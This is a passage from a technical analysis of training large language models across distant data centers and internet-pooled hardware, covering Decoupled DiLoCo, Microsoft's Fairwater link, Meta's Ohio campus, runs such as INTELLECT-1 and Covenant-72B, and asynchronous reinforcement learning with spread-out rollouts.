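In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners that were actually far apart, three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the links between these regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps, a speed that existing connections between data centers can provide. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center, and more than 20 times as fast as data parallelism over the same links.

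If the eight learners form a ring, each has to send 1.75 times the size of its 16-bit gradient, or about 336 billion bits, which takes roughly 67 to 168 seconds at every step. A fragment is one twenty-fourth of the model, so sending it takes only about 3 to 7 seconds, and the learners keep calculating in the meantime.

The factor of 20 is a poor guide to what a developer with money and time should do. The paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious large-scale project would reserve enough bandwidth in advance. With a better link, Nvidia kept 96% of single-site speed while synchronizing at every step, for a model 28 times as large. Decoupled DiLoCo is most attractive to developers who have to use existing links. The paper reports the speed of the 12-billion-parameter run but no test scores, so the evidence on quality comes from the other models.

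Google's announcement also gives bandwidth figures for eight data centers, 198 Gbps for data parallelism and 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo. These come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and accelerators that compute 95% of the time. Sending a twenty-fourth of the model at each step and using 4 bits per number instead of 16 together account for a factor of 96 of the reduction. Most of the rest probably comes from giving each transfer two whole steps to finish. The numbers cannot be compressed much further, because 4 bits raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32%.

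### Two sites 9,000 miles apart

Core Automation ran a test over a much longer distance in November 2026. Former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek had launched the company earlier that year, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The company's *Hitchhiker's guide to training on compute islands* describes the run, which trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters across two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, connected by a 25 Gbps link.

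The distance is nearly three quarters of the maximum between any two places on Earth, but a signal can cross it in about 72 milliseconds. The model's 16-bit gradient contains 512 billion bits, which take about 20 seconds to send at 25 Gbps. With 5-second steps and ordinary data parallelism, the accelerators would be computing only a fifth of the time. If the sites instead exchanged 4-bit changes once every 24 steps, they would need the link for 5 seconds in every two minutes. By this calculation, a 25 Gbps link is more than enough for low-communication training of a model this size, even between continents.

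Two is also the easiest number of sites, since Charles and colleagues found almost no loss of quality with two learners in their larger models. A good result with two sites is therefore weak evidence about how well ten would work. Even with two, measuring the quality lost by splitting the training requires a comparison with the same model trained on the same data at one site.

### The distance to frontier size

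All these models are small by the standards of leading developers. DeepSeek v3, for example, has 21 times as many parameters as Core Automation's model. The gap in computation is wider. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Google's run with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens took about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4, the largest training run known in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or about 17,000 times as many.

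The experiments make it fairly certain that learners can train useful models over ordinary long-distance links without waiting for one another. They also give some reason to expect good results at larger sizes, since earlier work found that the penalty for using eight learners shrinks as models grow. A frontier-size run would show whether that trend continues. Its developer would need to compare losses as well as benchmark scores, because wasted computation too small to show up in benchmark scores would still be expensive at that scale. Training the same model twice would double the bill, so the developer would probably have to compare the run's loss with one predicted from smaller data-parallel runs.

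Such a run would also replace simulated failures with real ones. The formula for cluster failures assumes that chips fail independently, but a power cut or a damaged cable can disable thousands at once. Decoupled learners should handle the loss of a whole site better than a single cluster would, if each site is its own learner. Bringing the site back may be harder, because it would have to copy a model with hundreds of billions of parameters over the same long-distance link.

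## What frontier developers have done across sites

Google has trained some of its most advanced models across several data centers since at least 2023, synchronizing the data centers at every training step. But those data centers were probably in one region, and no developer appears to have publicly reported pretraining a leading model across distant regions.

Company statements about computing across sites are easy to misread, because "multiple data centers" can mean neighboring buildings and "multiple clusters" can mean two groups of accelerators in the same building. The distinction matters because network requirements change with distance. Within a campus, an operator can lay as much of its own fiber between buildings as it likes. Campuses tens of kilometers apart need longer routes and different optical equipment, but a signal still travels between them in less than half a millisecond.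 Regions hundreds of kilometers apart depend on long-distance cables.

| Model or network | Stage | Location of the accelerators | Method | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra, 2023 | Pretraining | Several data centers, probably in one region | Data parallelism, synchronized at every step | Strong, except on distance |
| Google's Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Pretraining | Several data centers, probably in one region | Data parallelism, synchronized at every step | Strong, except on distance |
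| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 2025 | Pretraining | Several clusters, distance unknown | Undisclosed | Strong for several clusters, weak for several sites |
| Meta's Muse Wonder, 2026 | Pretraining and post-training | One campus in Ohio | Lockstep | Strong |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, 2026 | Pretraining | One site | Data parallelism between racks | Strong |
| Microsoft's Fairwater network | No specific run | Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart | Undisclosed | Strong for the link, none for a shared pretraining run |

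### Google's nearby campuses

The earliest confirmed case is Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models. According to the company's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google grouped its TPUs into pods of 4,096 and combined pods in multiple data centers. It used model parallelism inside each pod and data parallelism between pods, so the data centers only had to exchange gradients, which Google's network was fast enough to do at every training step. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that the training covered multiple sites and multiple clusters within those sites, so the data centers were probably not just neighboring buildings.

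*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same method with pods of 8,960 newer TPUs. By then, hardware failures were interrupting training several times an hour. Despite these interruptions, Gemini 2.5 had a goodput (the share of time spent on useful training) of 93%, according to Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. They give 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on a smaller scale.

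These figures do not show how much the distance between sites slowed Google down, because goodput counts time lost to failures but not network delays that make every normal step a little longer.

Neither Gemini report gives the distance between the data centers. The best clue is in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which describes Google's software as able to divide synchronous training among several campuses within a region. Around Omaha, for example, Google had three sites about 15 miles (24 km) apart and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It was also developing three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, and the analysis describes joining the two regions as something Google could do later. This doesn't prove where Google trained Gemini, but it makes distances of tens of kilometers more likely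 than thousands.

Patel and colleagues expected developers to synchronize less often once they trained across regions, partly because a signal takes 43 milliseconds to travel between the US coasts and back. That delay adds less than 1% to a five-second step, so it is a smaller obstacle than they suggest. Google still synchronized at every step when it trained Gemini 2.5, which came out the following year. It has since developed Decoupled DiLoCo, but has only published experiments with that method on much smaller models.

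### OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI

OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said this was necessary because the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster." In the remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, he doesn't say how far apart the clusters were or how OpenAI trained across them, so they could have been on one campus or in different states.

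GPT-5 probably put less strain on OpenAI's clusters than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that better post-training let OpenAI reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. A better training method can therefore make a run fit into one cluster again, at least for a while.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. He took this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across data centers. Contracts of that size are good evidence that Microsoft wanted to move a lot of data between sites, but weaker evidence about training, because the same fiber can carry customers' requests and copies of files.

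The evidence about Anthropic is weaker still. In 2024 Patel and colleagues named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as companies already carrying out plans to train across several campuses, but this does not show that Anthropic has completed such a run. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in Indiana is a single campus, with seven buildings on about 1,200 acres (5 square kilometers), although GeekWire compares it to Microsoft's network of distant sites. The size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 does not show whether any of the company's runs have extended beyond that site.

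### Meta's million-GPU campus

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its latest frontier models, called Muse Wonder, on the first phase of its cluster in New Albany, Ohio. The cluster operates as one machine and now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several connected buildings. The buildings all lie within about 10 km, so this is one site, and the Muse Wonder runs provide little evidence about training across regions.

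They do help to show how large a single site can become before failures make it unworkable. Meta achieved a goodput of more than 85% in pretraining, with one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours on average. It has since improved this to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, and it plans to have about a million GPUs working in lockstep. At the improved rate, a run on a million GPUs would have an interruption every

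$$\frac{54{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ GPUs}} = 0.054 \text{ hours} \approx 194 \text{ seconds}$$

To keep its goodput at 85%, Meta would have to restart the run within about 34 seconds of each interruption. That is demanding, but lockstep training on a million chips looks more practical here than in Google's simulations for Decoupled DiLoCo. Google's researchers assumed one failure per chip per year, about six times the rate at which Meta's GPUs interrupt a run. At Meta's rate, a million GPUs would have about as many interruptions as 160,000 chips in the simulation. An elastic cluster of roughly that size had a simulated goodput of 88%.

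Failures alone may therefore not force developers to split even a very large campus into independent learners. Google's goodput of 93% likewise suggests that failures can be manageable across several data centers, although Google and Meta use different chips and may count lost time differently.

### Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft has announced the most ambitious network so far for training across regions. In November 2025, the company said it had connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, through a dedicated fiber network that it calls an AI wide area network (AI WAN). Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company had deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, some of it new and some bought years earlier for other purposes.

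Microsoft's descriptions of how it would use the two sites do not quite match. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, contrasted ordinary data centers, which run millions of separate applications, with Fairwater, which he called "a network of sites supporting that one job." But Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud business, wrote in *Infinite scale* that training is no longer a single job but a range of workloads, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and that the network lets Microsoft assign them to different sites. He also wrote that each Fairwater data center runs a single cluster.

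The two accounts are compatible if "one job" means all the work of making a model. Wisconsin could pretrain a model while Atlanta generates training data and tests earlier versions. The sites would exchange finished data and copies of the model rather than gradients at every step. Other developers already divide work this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 6,144 GPUs and running the post-training sandboxes, isolated environments in which the model attempted tasks, on more than 20 clusters in four regions.

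Microsoft seems to regard training across multiple regions as a goal rather than an established practice. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, described training in which every GPU shares its results with all the others and they all update the model at the same time. He said that developers would need to train across multiple regions, but that nobody had really run into the problem yet because nobody had reached the necessary scale.

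The construction dates support this reading. Atlanta began operating in October 2025, but Wisconsin's first building didn't begin operating until April 16, 2026, according to Epoch AI. Wisconsin was not fully operational when Microsoft announced that the sites were connected, so a large pretraining run across both was still some way off.

There appears to be no public report of such a run since then. Microsoft used a single cluster of 8,192 GPUs in MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, and trained MAI-Base-1, a trillion-parameter model, on the same number of GPUs at one site. Neither task needed a second site, because the 8,192 GPUs have the computing power of about 20,000 H100s, less than 5% of what Wisconsin has now. The results therefore don't show that the link to Atlanta is inadequate. OpenAI probably uses Fairwater too, and it could have trained a larger model across both sites without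 announcing it.

The distance itself should not prevent this, since Wisconsin and Atlanta are only slightly farther apart than the two data centers in Nvidia's test, which ran at 96% of single-site speed. The bandwidth between Wisconsin and Atlanta is less certain. Guthrie said in 2025 that the AI WAN supported up to 400 Tbps. If all of that were available to the two sites, they could exchange the 16-bit gradient of a trillion-parameter model in 0.04 seconds.

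However, Microsoft says it designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. The gradient of a 100-trillion-parameter model would take 4 seconds to send, nearly as long as a training step in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. At that size, Microsoft would need longer steps, less frequent synchronization or several times the bandwidth.

### Why one campus is easier

Microsoft is also making the Wisconsin site much larger. Its current plan has 11 buildings, nine of which replace an earlier design for part of the site. Epoch AI projects that the site's computing power will grow tenfold by the second quarter of 2028. So although Microsoft has invested in a network between regions, it also wants as many accelerators as possible in one place.

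Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 at one site mainly to reduce variation, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese reading notes on Microsoft's technical report. The accelerators were of the same generation, and the scheduling software and storage behaved predictably, so engineers had fewer possible causes to check if a run slowed down.

Microsoft AI (2026) made its pretraining reproducible down to the last bit. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Microsoft therefore fixed the order of additions, even though this slowed training. Two runs with the same settings then produce identical models, which helps engineers tell whether an unexpected result comes from faulty hardware or a software change. The guarantee holds only for a fixed arrangement of hardware, so a run that loses a site for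 an hour and continues without it would be much harder to repeat.

The site also has its own fast storage, so Microsoft could save copies of the model there often and reload one quickly after a failure. Accelerators at a distant site would also need a local copy, or would have to wait for one. Sending a trillion-parameter model and its training records over a 5 Gbps link would take more than seven hours.

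A training run spread across several sites also has more ways to fail, although this is easy to exaggerate. Microsoft chose Atlanta partly because its electricity supply could be available 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year. If ten such sites trained in lockstep and their outages never overlapped, the run would lose about nine hours a year, or 0.1% of the time, plus the time needed to restart. Chip failures are a bigger problem, but they happen about as often whether the same number of chips is in ten buildings or one.

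The extra risk comes mostly from the long cables and from coordinating more equipment. Networks at different sites may also use different technologies. Microsoft connected the racks for MAI-Base-1 with InfiniBand. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia's long-distance version of InfiniBand reached only 40 km and had little bandwidth, and that even Microsoft used Ethernet between data centers.

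### Room for heavy communication

Developers who build everything on one campus can use training methods that send a great deal of data. Inside Fairwater, each GPU can communicate with others at 800 Gbps, so 100,000 GPUs have a total capacity of 80 Pbps. This is 200 times the 400 Tbps that Guthrie gave for the AI WAN. Data parallelism needs only a small part of that 80 Pbps between sites, but other methods can use much more.

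Microsoft AI used surprisingly little of this freedom when training MAI-Base-1. It kept the traffic among the model's experts inside racks of 64 GPUs and used data parallelism between racks. Google used a similar arrangement for Gemini Ultra, with pods instead of racks. In principle, Microsoft could have placed some of the racks at another site and combined their gradients over a long link.

Communication was still a bottleneck. In an earlier version of the model, exchanges between racks were one of the three main causes of delay. Letting the network equipment read GPU memory directly made training about 1.1 times as fast overall.

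The final version was larger and no longer fitted comfortably in memory. Microsoft first tried fully sharded data parallelism, but the backward pass spent too long waiting for the GPUs to gather parameters. The engineers solved this by moving some activations to the servers' ordinary memory, so the GPUs could keep the parameters they had gathered.

On one campus, the engineers could try the more demanding method, measure the slowdown and change their minds. If half the racks had been 700 miles away, they would have had to rule that method out from the start or confine the gathering to each site. A single campus therefore helps more than the network traffic of a finished training run suggests, because the developer may have tried several other methods before settling on the one it used.

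### Why power pushes the other way

Microsoft says it built its second Fairwater site so far from the first because there was not enough land and power in one place. In *Infinite scale*, the company likewise says that the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. GeekWire notes that spreading out the sites also keeps Microsoft from depending on the electricity available in one part of the country.

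The power available at a single site may soon become a more serious limit. Transformer cites a prediction that a frontier training run will need 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough to power New York City. Epoch AI projects that the computing equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin, one of the largest planned sites, will draw about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, less than half of what such a run would need.

A large synchronized run also puts an unusual strain on the power grid. All the GPUs calculate and then wait at the same time, so their demand for electricity rises and falls together. Microsoft deals with this by giving GPUs extra work while they wait, limiting their power draw and storing energy on site. Dividing the GPUs among regions would not stop the swings, but each grid connection would handle only part of them.

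Companies can combine the two approaches by first filling a campus and then connecting it to others. They will probably use nearby campuses before distant ones, as Google seems to have done. If a developer can find another gigawatt 50 km away, it gets most of the extra power without a link across several states.

### What the preference for large sites shows

Transformer argues that distance must reduce efficiency substantially, because companies keep trying to build giant data centers despite the difficulty of powering them. This is reasonable evidence that one site is better than several of the same total size. But it does not show that the loss of efficiency is large, let alone that training across sites fails.

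Even a small loss of efficiency would be enough to explain the preference for a single site. If training across two sites wasted 5% of a $50 billion cluster, the loss would be $2.5 billion, not counting the cost of the link and the engineers' time. A company would choose one site if it could get enough power there, but it would still choose two if the alternative were to leave half the accelerators unbuilt.

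The lack of published runs across regions is also only weak evidence that they are impractical. The largest sites are new, and until recently few companies had a model too large for one of them. Developers also have commercial reasons not to disclose such runs. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies had practically stopped publishing their methods for handling failures in large runs because the methods had become so valuable. But a successful run between Wisconsin and Atlanta would be excellent publicity for Microsoft's network, so the fact that the company hasn't announced one is at least a small reason to doubt that it has happened.

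The companies' preference matters less for a defender in an emergency, who has to use the sites that already exist. A company planning for 2028 can choose between one large campus and two smaller ones, while the defender can only choose how many existing sites to use. Suppose two equal sites lose 20% of their combined output to slow links and idle accelerators. A company with a better option would not build that way, but the two sites would still do 1.6 times as much work as one site alone.

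## Runs pooled from many owners over the internet

Several start-ups have trained language models on accelerators that belong to dozens or hundreds of owners and communicate over ordinary internet connections. This is the hardest way to pool scattered chips because the links are slow, the machines differ, and an owner can leave at any moment.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Participants | Outcome |
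|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30 contributors, up to 14 servers at once | Finished |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | Apparently stopped early |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 at once | Finished |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, about 60 at once | Ended after 40 days |

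The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates, at six operations per parameter for each token.

### INTELLECT-1

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days in the fall of 2024. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 companies and individuals lent servers with eight H100s each. At most 14 servers, or 112 GPUs, worked at once, in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia.

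The method was DiLoCo with few changes. Each server trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then the servers averaged their changes to the model around a ring. Averaging this rarely and sending only 8 bits per number cut traffic to 1/400 of what ordinary data parallelism needs.

The time for one exchange depended on where the servers were:

| Location of the servers | Median exchange | Share of time spent calculating |
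|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 86% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83% |

The main problem was bandwidth rather than signal delay, because connections between continents were slower and less predictable. Fast connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so a background program kept measuring the links and rearranging the ring to avoid the worst ones. The private network software that joined the servers was also a bottleneck.

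Servers joining or leaving caused some trouble too. When a server joined, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model. Once, four of 12 servers dropped out together, and the engineers went back to a saved copy.

The finished model performed about as well as expected for the amount of computation used to train it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 37.5%, compared with 35.1% for Meta's LLaMA-7B and 46.9% for LLaMA-13B, both trained in the ordinary way on the same number of tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 72%, lower than both LLaMA models. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that used a similar amount of computation.

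### Covenant-72B

The largest finished run of this kind came a little over a year later. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. Anyone who supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join the training, and an average of 16.9 participants contributed to each update.

They synchronized every 30 steps and compressed their changes much more heavily. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Error feedback carried the rest forward into later updates. This averaged 0.22 bits per parameter, so a complete update for 72 billion parameters was only about 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes.

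The GPUs calculated for 20 minutes between exchanges of 70 seconds each, so they were calculating about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report this for links of at most 500 megabits per second (Mbps) down and 110 Mbps up, but these figures are inconsistent. Every participant had to download the updates of up to 19 others, about 300 billion bits, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbps. Downloading them in 70 seconds would require more than 4 gigabits per second (Gbps). Perhaps the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs separately. Either way, the run is better evidence for links of a few Gbps than for home connections.

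Because the participants were strangers, a program called a validator also checked their work. It tested whether a sample of the submitted updates reduced the model's error, and whether they helped more on the data assigned to the participant who sent them than on other data. An update that did not help more on the assigned data might have been copied from someone else. Participants whose updates passed earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and about 30% of the submissions went unused, partly because the organizers wanted spare participants ready to replace any who left. A group of known companies under contract could probably avoid most of this waste.

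### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues gave Covenant-72B, two earlier internet-trained models and three models from ordinary clusters the same seven tests:

| Model | Trained | Operations | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 57.7 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | In a cluster | 8 × 10²² | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 49.0 | 24.2 |
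| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | In a cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In a cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 71.3 | 65.6 |

(INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here because the models saw no worked examples before answering.)

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2, which used slightly more computation. The method is therefore unlikely to have reduced quality by much, but the comparison can't show exactly how much because the models were trained on different data. Covenant-72B also finished its pretraining on a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to train better models with the same amount of computation.

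Consilience 40B used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every test, and its MMLU score is what guessing among four answers would give. Its developer, Nous Research, used a method that synchronizes at every step but sends very little each time. According to the company's *Democratizing AI*, participants could send only the sign of each selected number, plus or minus, and not its size.

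Nous seems to have stopped the run early, so the low scores don't show that this compression failed. The tested checkpoint dates from August 2025. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* then announced a move "from provability to performance", with smaller experiments to find a better mix of training data. Nous also turned to post-training, and Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that it later used its network to post-train that model. A run that stops early usually misses the final phase in which developers lower the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters), which tends to improve a model noticeably.

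### Pluralis-8B and consumer GPUs

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B needed participants with servers large enough to hold the whole model. The start-up Pluralis tried to remove that requirement. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from May 14 to June 23, 2026, in which most of the contributed machines had consumer GPUs. A contributor needed one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, a 200 Mbps connection and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

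The run used a pipeline of seven stages, and each machine held only one. Pipelines normally send too much data for such connections. The activations for one 4,096-token passage contain 671 million bits, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbps. Pluralis built the model so that these activations always fit a much simpler pattern, so the machines could send a hundredth as much data without losing any information. Machines with the same stage also averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

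Training continued at about 170,000 tokens per second even as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of theoretical computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable model on a cluster of H100s.

Network delay mattered more here than it does for data parallelism, because every passage had to travel through all seven stages and back. Contributors with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest. Slower hardware explains part of that gap, since the distant machines also tended to have slower GPUs. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference.

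The model's quality is harder to judge. Its loss was slightly higher than that of a reference model trained in one cluster. But the reference used the same compressed design and partial averaging, so the comparison shows only the effect of unreliable machines, not any effect of the compression. Pluralis also stopped training after 60,000 steps, though it had planned the learning rate for 154,900.

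The combined theoretical speed of these machines was only about that of 40 H100s. Pluralis supplied at least 30% of it, running the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and keeping four more in each of the other stages.

Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them at some point, but never many more than 60 machines at once. Adding machines to a stage makes it harder to keep the copies of that stage in agreement, so Avraham and colleagues left the last stage as the bottleneck rather than add machines to it.

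In September 2026, Pluralis trained a model with 13 billion parameters. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* calls the run a systems test. It processed only 62 billion tokens, so it took about a sixth of the computation of the earlier Pluralis-8B. No internet run published since March 2026 appears to have been larger than Covenant-72B.

### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models, such as Grok 4. Finishing Covenant-72B did not change that ratio, since Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Frontier runs have probably grown since Grok 4. If they kept to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, the largest would now use nine or ten times as much computation as Grok 4, and about 10,000 times as much as the largest internet runs.

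Epoch AI also compared speeds. It put the largest active network, the one that was training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, about 300 times less than Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. The details that Lidin and colleagues published imply a much lower speed. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 steps per round. With 16.9 participants and rounds of just over 21 minutes, that gives

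$$\frac{16.9 \times 30 \times 192 \times 2{,}048 \times 6 \times 72 \times 10^{9}}{1{,}270 \text{ seconds}} \approx 7 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations per second}$$

The lower estimate of the network's computing speed is about 4,000 times less than Fairwater Atlanta's. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, possibly because it counted what the GPUs could do in theory. Colossus 2, now the largest site, is roughly twice as fast as Atlanta was in Epoch AI's comparison. That makes it about 700 times as fast as the network by Epoch AI's estimate and nearly 10,000 times as fast by the lower one.

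Internet runs had been growing much faster than frontier runs. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in internet runs had increased about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

The record for computation in a pooled run has grown more slowly recently. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 16 months before the Covenant-72B report. That is growth of a little under fivefold a year, about the same as for frontier training runs. Two runs are a weak basis for a trend, but if both rates held, pooled runs would not catch up with the frontier.

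Epoch AI's own doubts were about hardware. It looked at how large other pooled networks had become:

- Folding@home, at its peak speed, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. This is on the scale of GPT-4 and a small fraction of Grok 4.
- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a data center of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

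From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that networks pooled over the internet could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Reaching the upper end would require as much investment as Bitcoin has attracted. Frontier companies have little reason to join, because they can build data centers that train more efficiently.

### Bandwidth or hardware

Epoch AI did not expect bandwidth to be the limiting factor. It estimated that heavier compression than INTELLECT-1 used would allow a model eight times as large to be trained over the same links. If the training data grew in proportion, the run would need 64 times as much computation.

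Covenant-72B came close to that size but not to that amount of computation. Its model was 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1 but was trained on nearly the same amount of data. On average, only about 135 GPUs contributed, and they took roughly 80 days to process 1.1 trillion tokens. At that rate, seven times as much data would have taken about a year and a half.

Faster links would hardly have helped, since even instant communication would have saved the participants only 70 seconds out of every 21 minutes. At its actual speed, the network would need more than 200 years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training required.

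If each of 20 participants brought a data center with 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of a single server, together they would have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2. At the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI assumes, they could match Grok 4's training computation in about ten days. There would still be 20 learners, a number that worked for Covenant-72B.

The links would then matter more, because larger data centers finish their calculations sooner. With Covenant-72B's compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model contains about 220 billion bits, and each participant has to download 19 such updates. If 30 steps take 150 seconds, this requires about 28 Gbps, even if the sites keep training during the exchange. Large data centers can often get such connections, but they would have to arrange them, because they would spend most of their time waiting with the few Gbps that were enough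 for Covenant-72B.

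## Reinforcement learning with rollouts spread among sites

Developers can often improve a capable model without another pretraining run. In reinforcement learning (RL), now a major part of post-training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, might be the solution to a mathematics problem or an hour of work on a piece of software. Machines don't need to exchange data with one another while generating rollouts, so they can be in different countries.

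### What the machines send each other

SemiAnalysis describes a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as the standard among open-source developers. It compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The trainer, a cluster that updates the model, sends the current parameters to the rollout machines.
2. The rollout machines generate a group of attempts, perhaps 16, at each of several hundred tasks.
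3. A scorer grades every attempt. For a programming task, it can run the code and check whether it passes a set of tests.
4. The trainer collects the attempts and scores, calculates a gradient and updates the model.

The update depends on how much better or worse each attempt did than its group. In the simplest version, this advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25, so the trainer makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

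Rollouts take up little bandwidth. For example, 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each contain 41 million tokens, or about 330 megabytes at 8 bytes per token, which is enough to record each token and the probability the model gave it. The 16-bit gradient of even a 32-billion-parameter model is nearly 200 times as large. Sending the parameters to the rollout machines usually transfers more data than sending the rollouts back, but the machines never have to combine their results with one another.

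These transfers also happen less often. A pretraining step may take a few seconds, whereas NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* reports that an RL step takes about seven minutes for most kinds of task and longer for software engineering.

### Working with an older model

In synchronous RL, the rollout machines and the trainer take turns. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters of 8 bits each. Sending these 8 trillion bits over a 25 Gbps link takes 320 seconds. If the rollouts then take 10 minutes and the update takes five, a full cycle lasts just over 20 minutes. The rollout machines are busy for about half of that time and the trainer for about a quarter.

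Asynchronous RL removes most of this waiting. When the trainer finishes version 10 of the model, it starts sending that version to the rollout machines and immediately begins calculating version 11 from rollouts that have already arrived. The rollout machines keep using an older version until they have received all of version 10. By the time their next rollouts reach the trainer, it may be working on version 13.

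The number of updates between the version that generated a rollout and the version that learns from it is the rollout's staleness, or lag. It is roughly

$$k \approx \frac{t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{rollout}} + t_{\text{score}}}{t_{\text{step}}}$$

In the example, if scoring takes almost no time, the lag is $(320 + 600)/300$, or about three steps, compared with two if everything were in one building. If each rollout took an hour, the lag would be 13 steps with the slow link and 12 without it. Distance therefore adds little to staleness on long tasks, where the lag comes mainly from the time the model takes to finish a rollout.

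Slower sites don't have to hold up the rest. The system in *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) gives each site a share of the tasks that matches its speed and bandwidth, so that all sites finish within a lag of one step. If a site doesn't report back in time, the system reassigns its tasks to other sites.

### Sending only the changes

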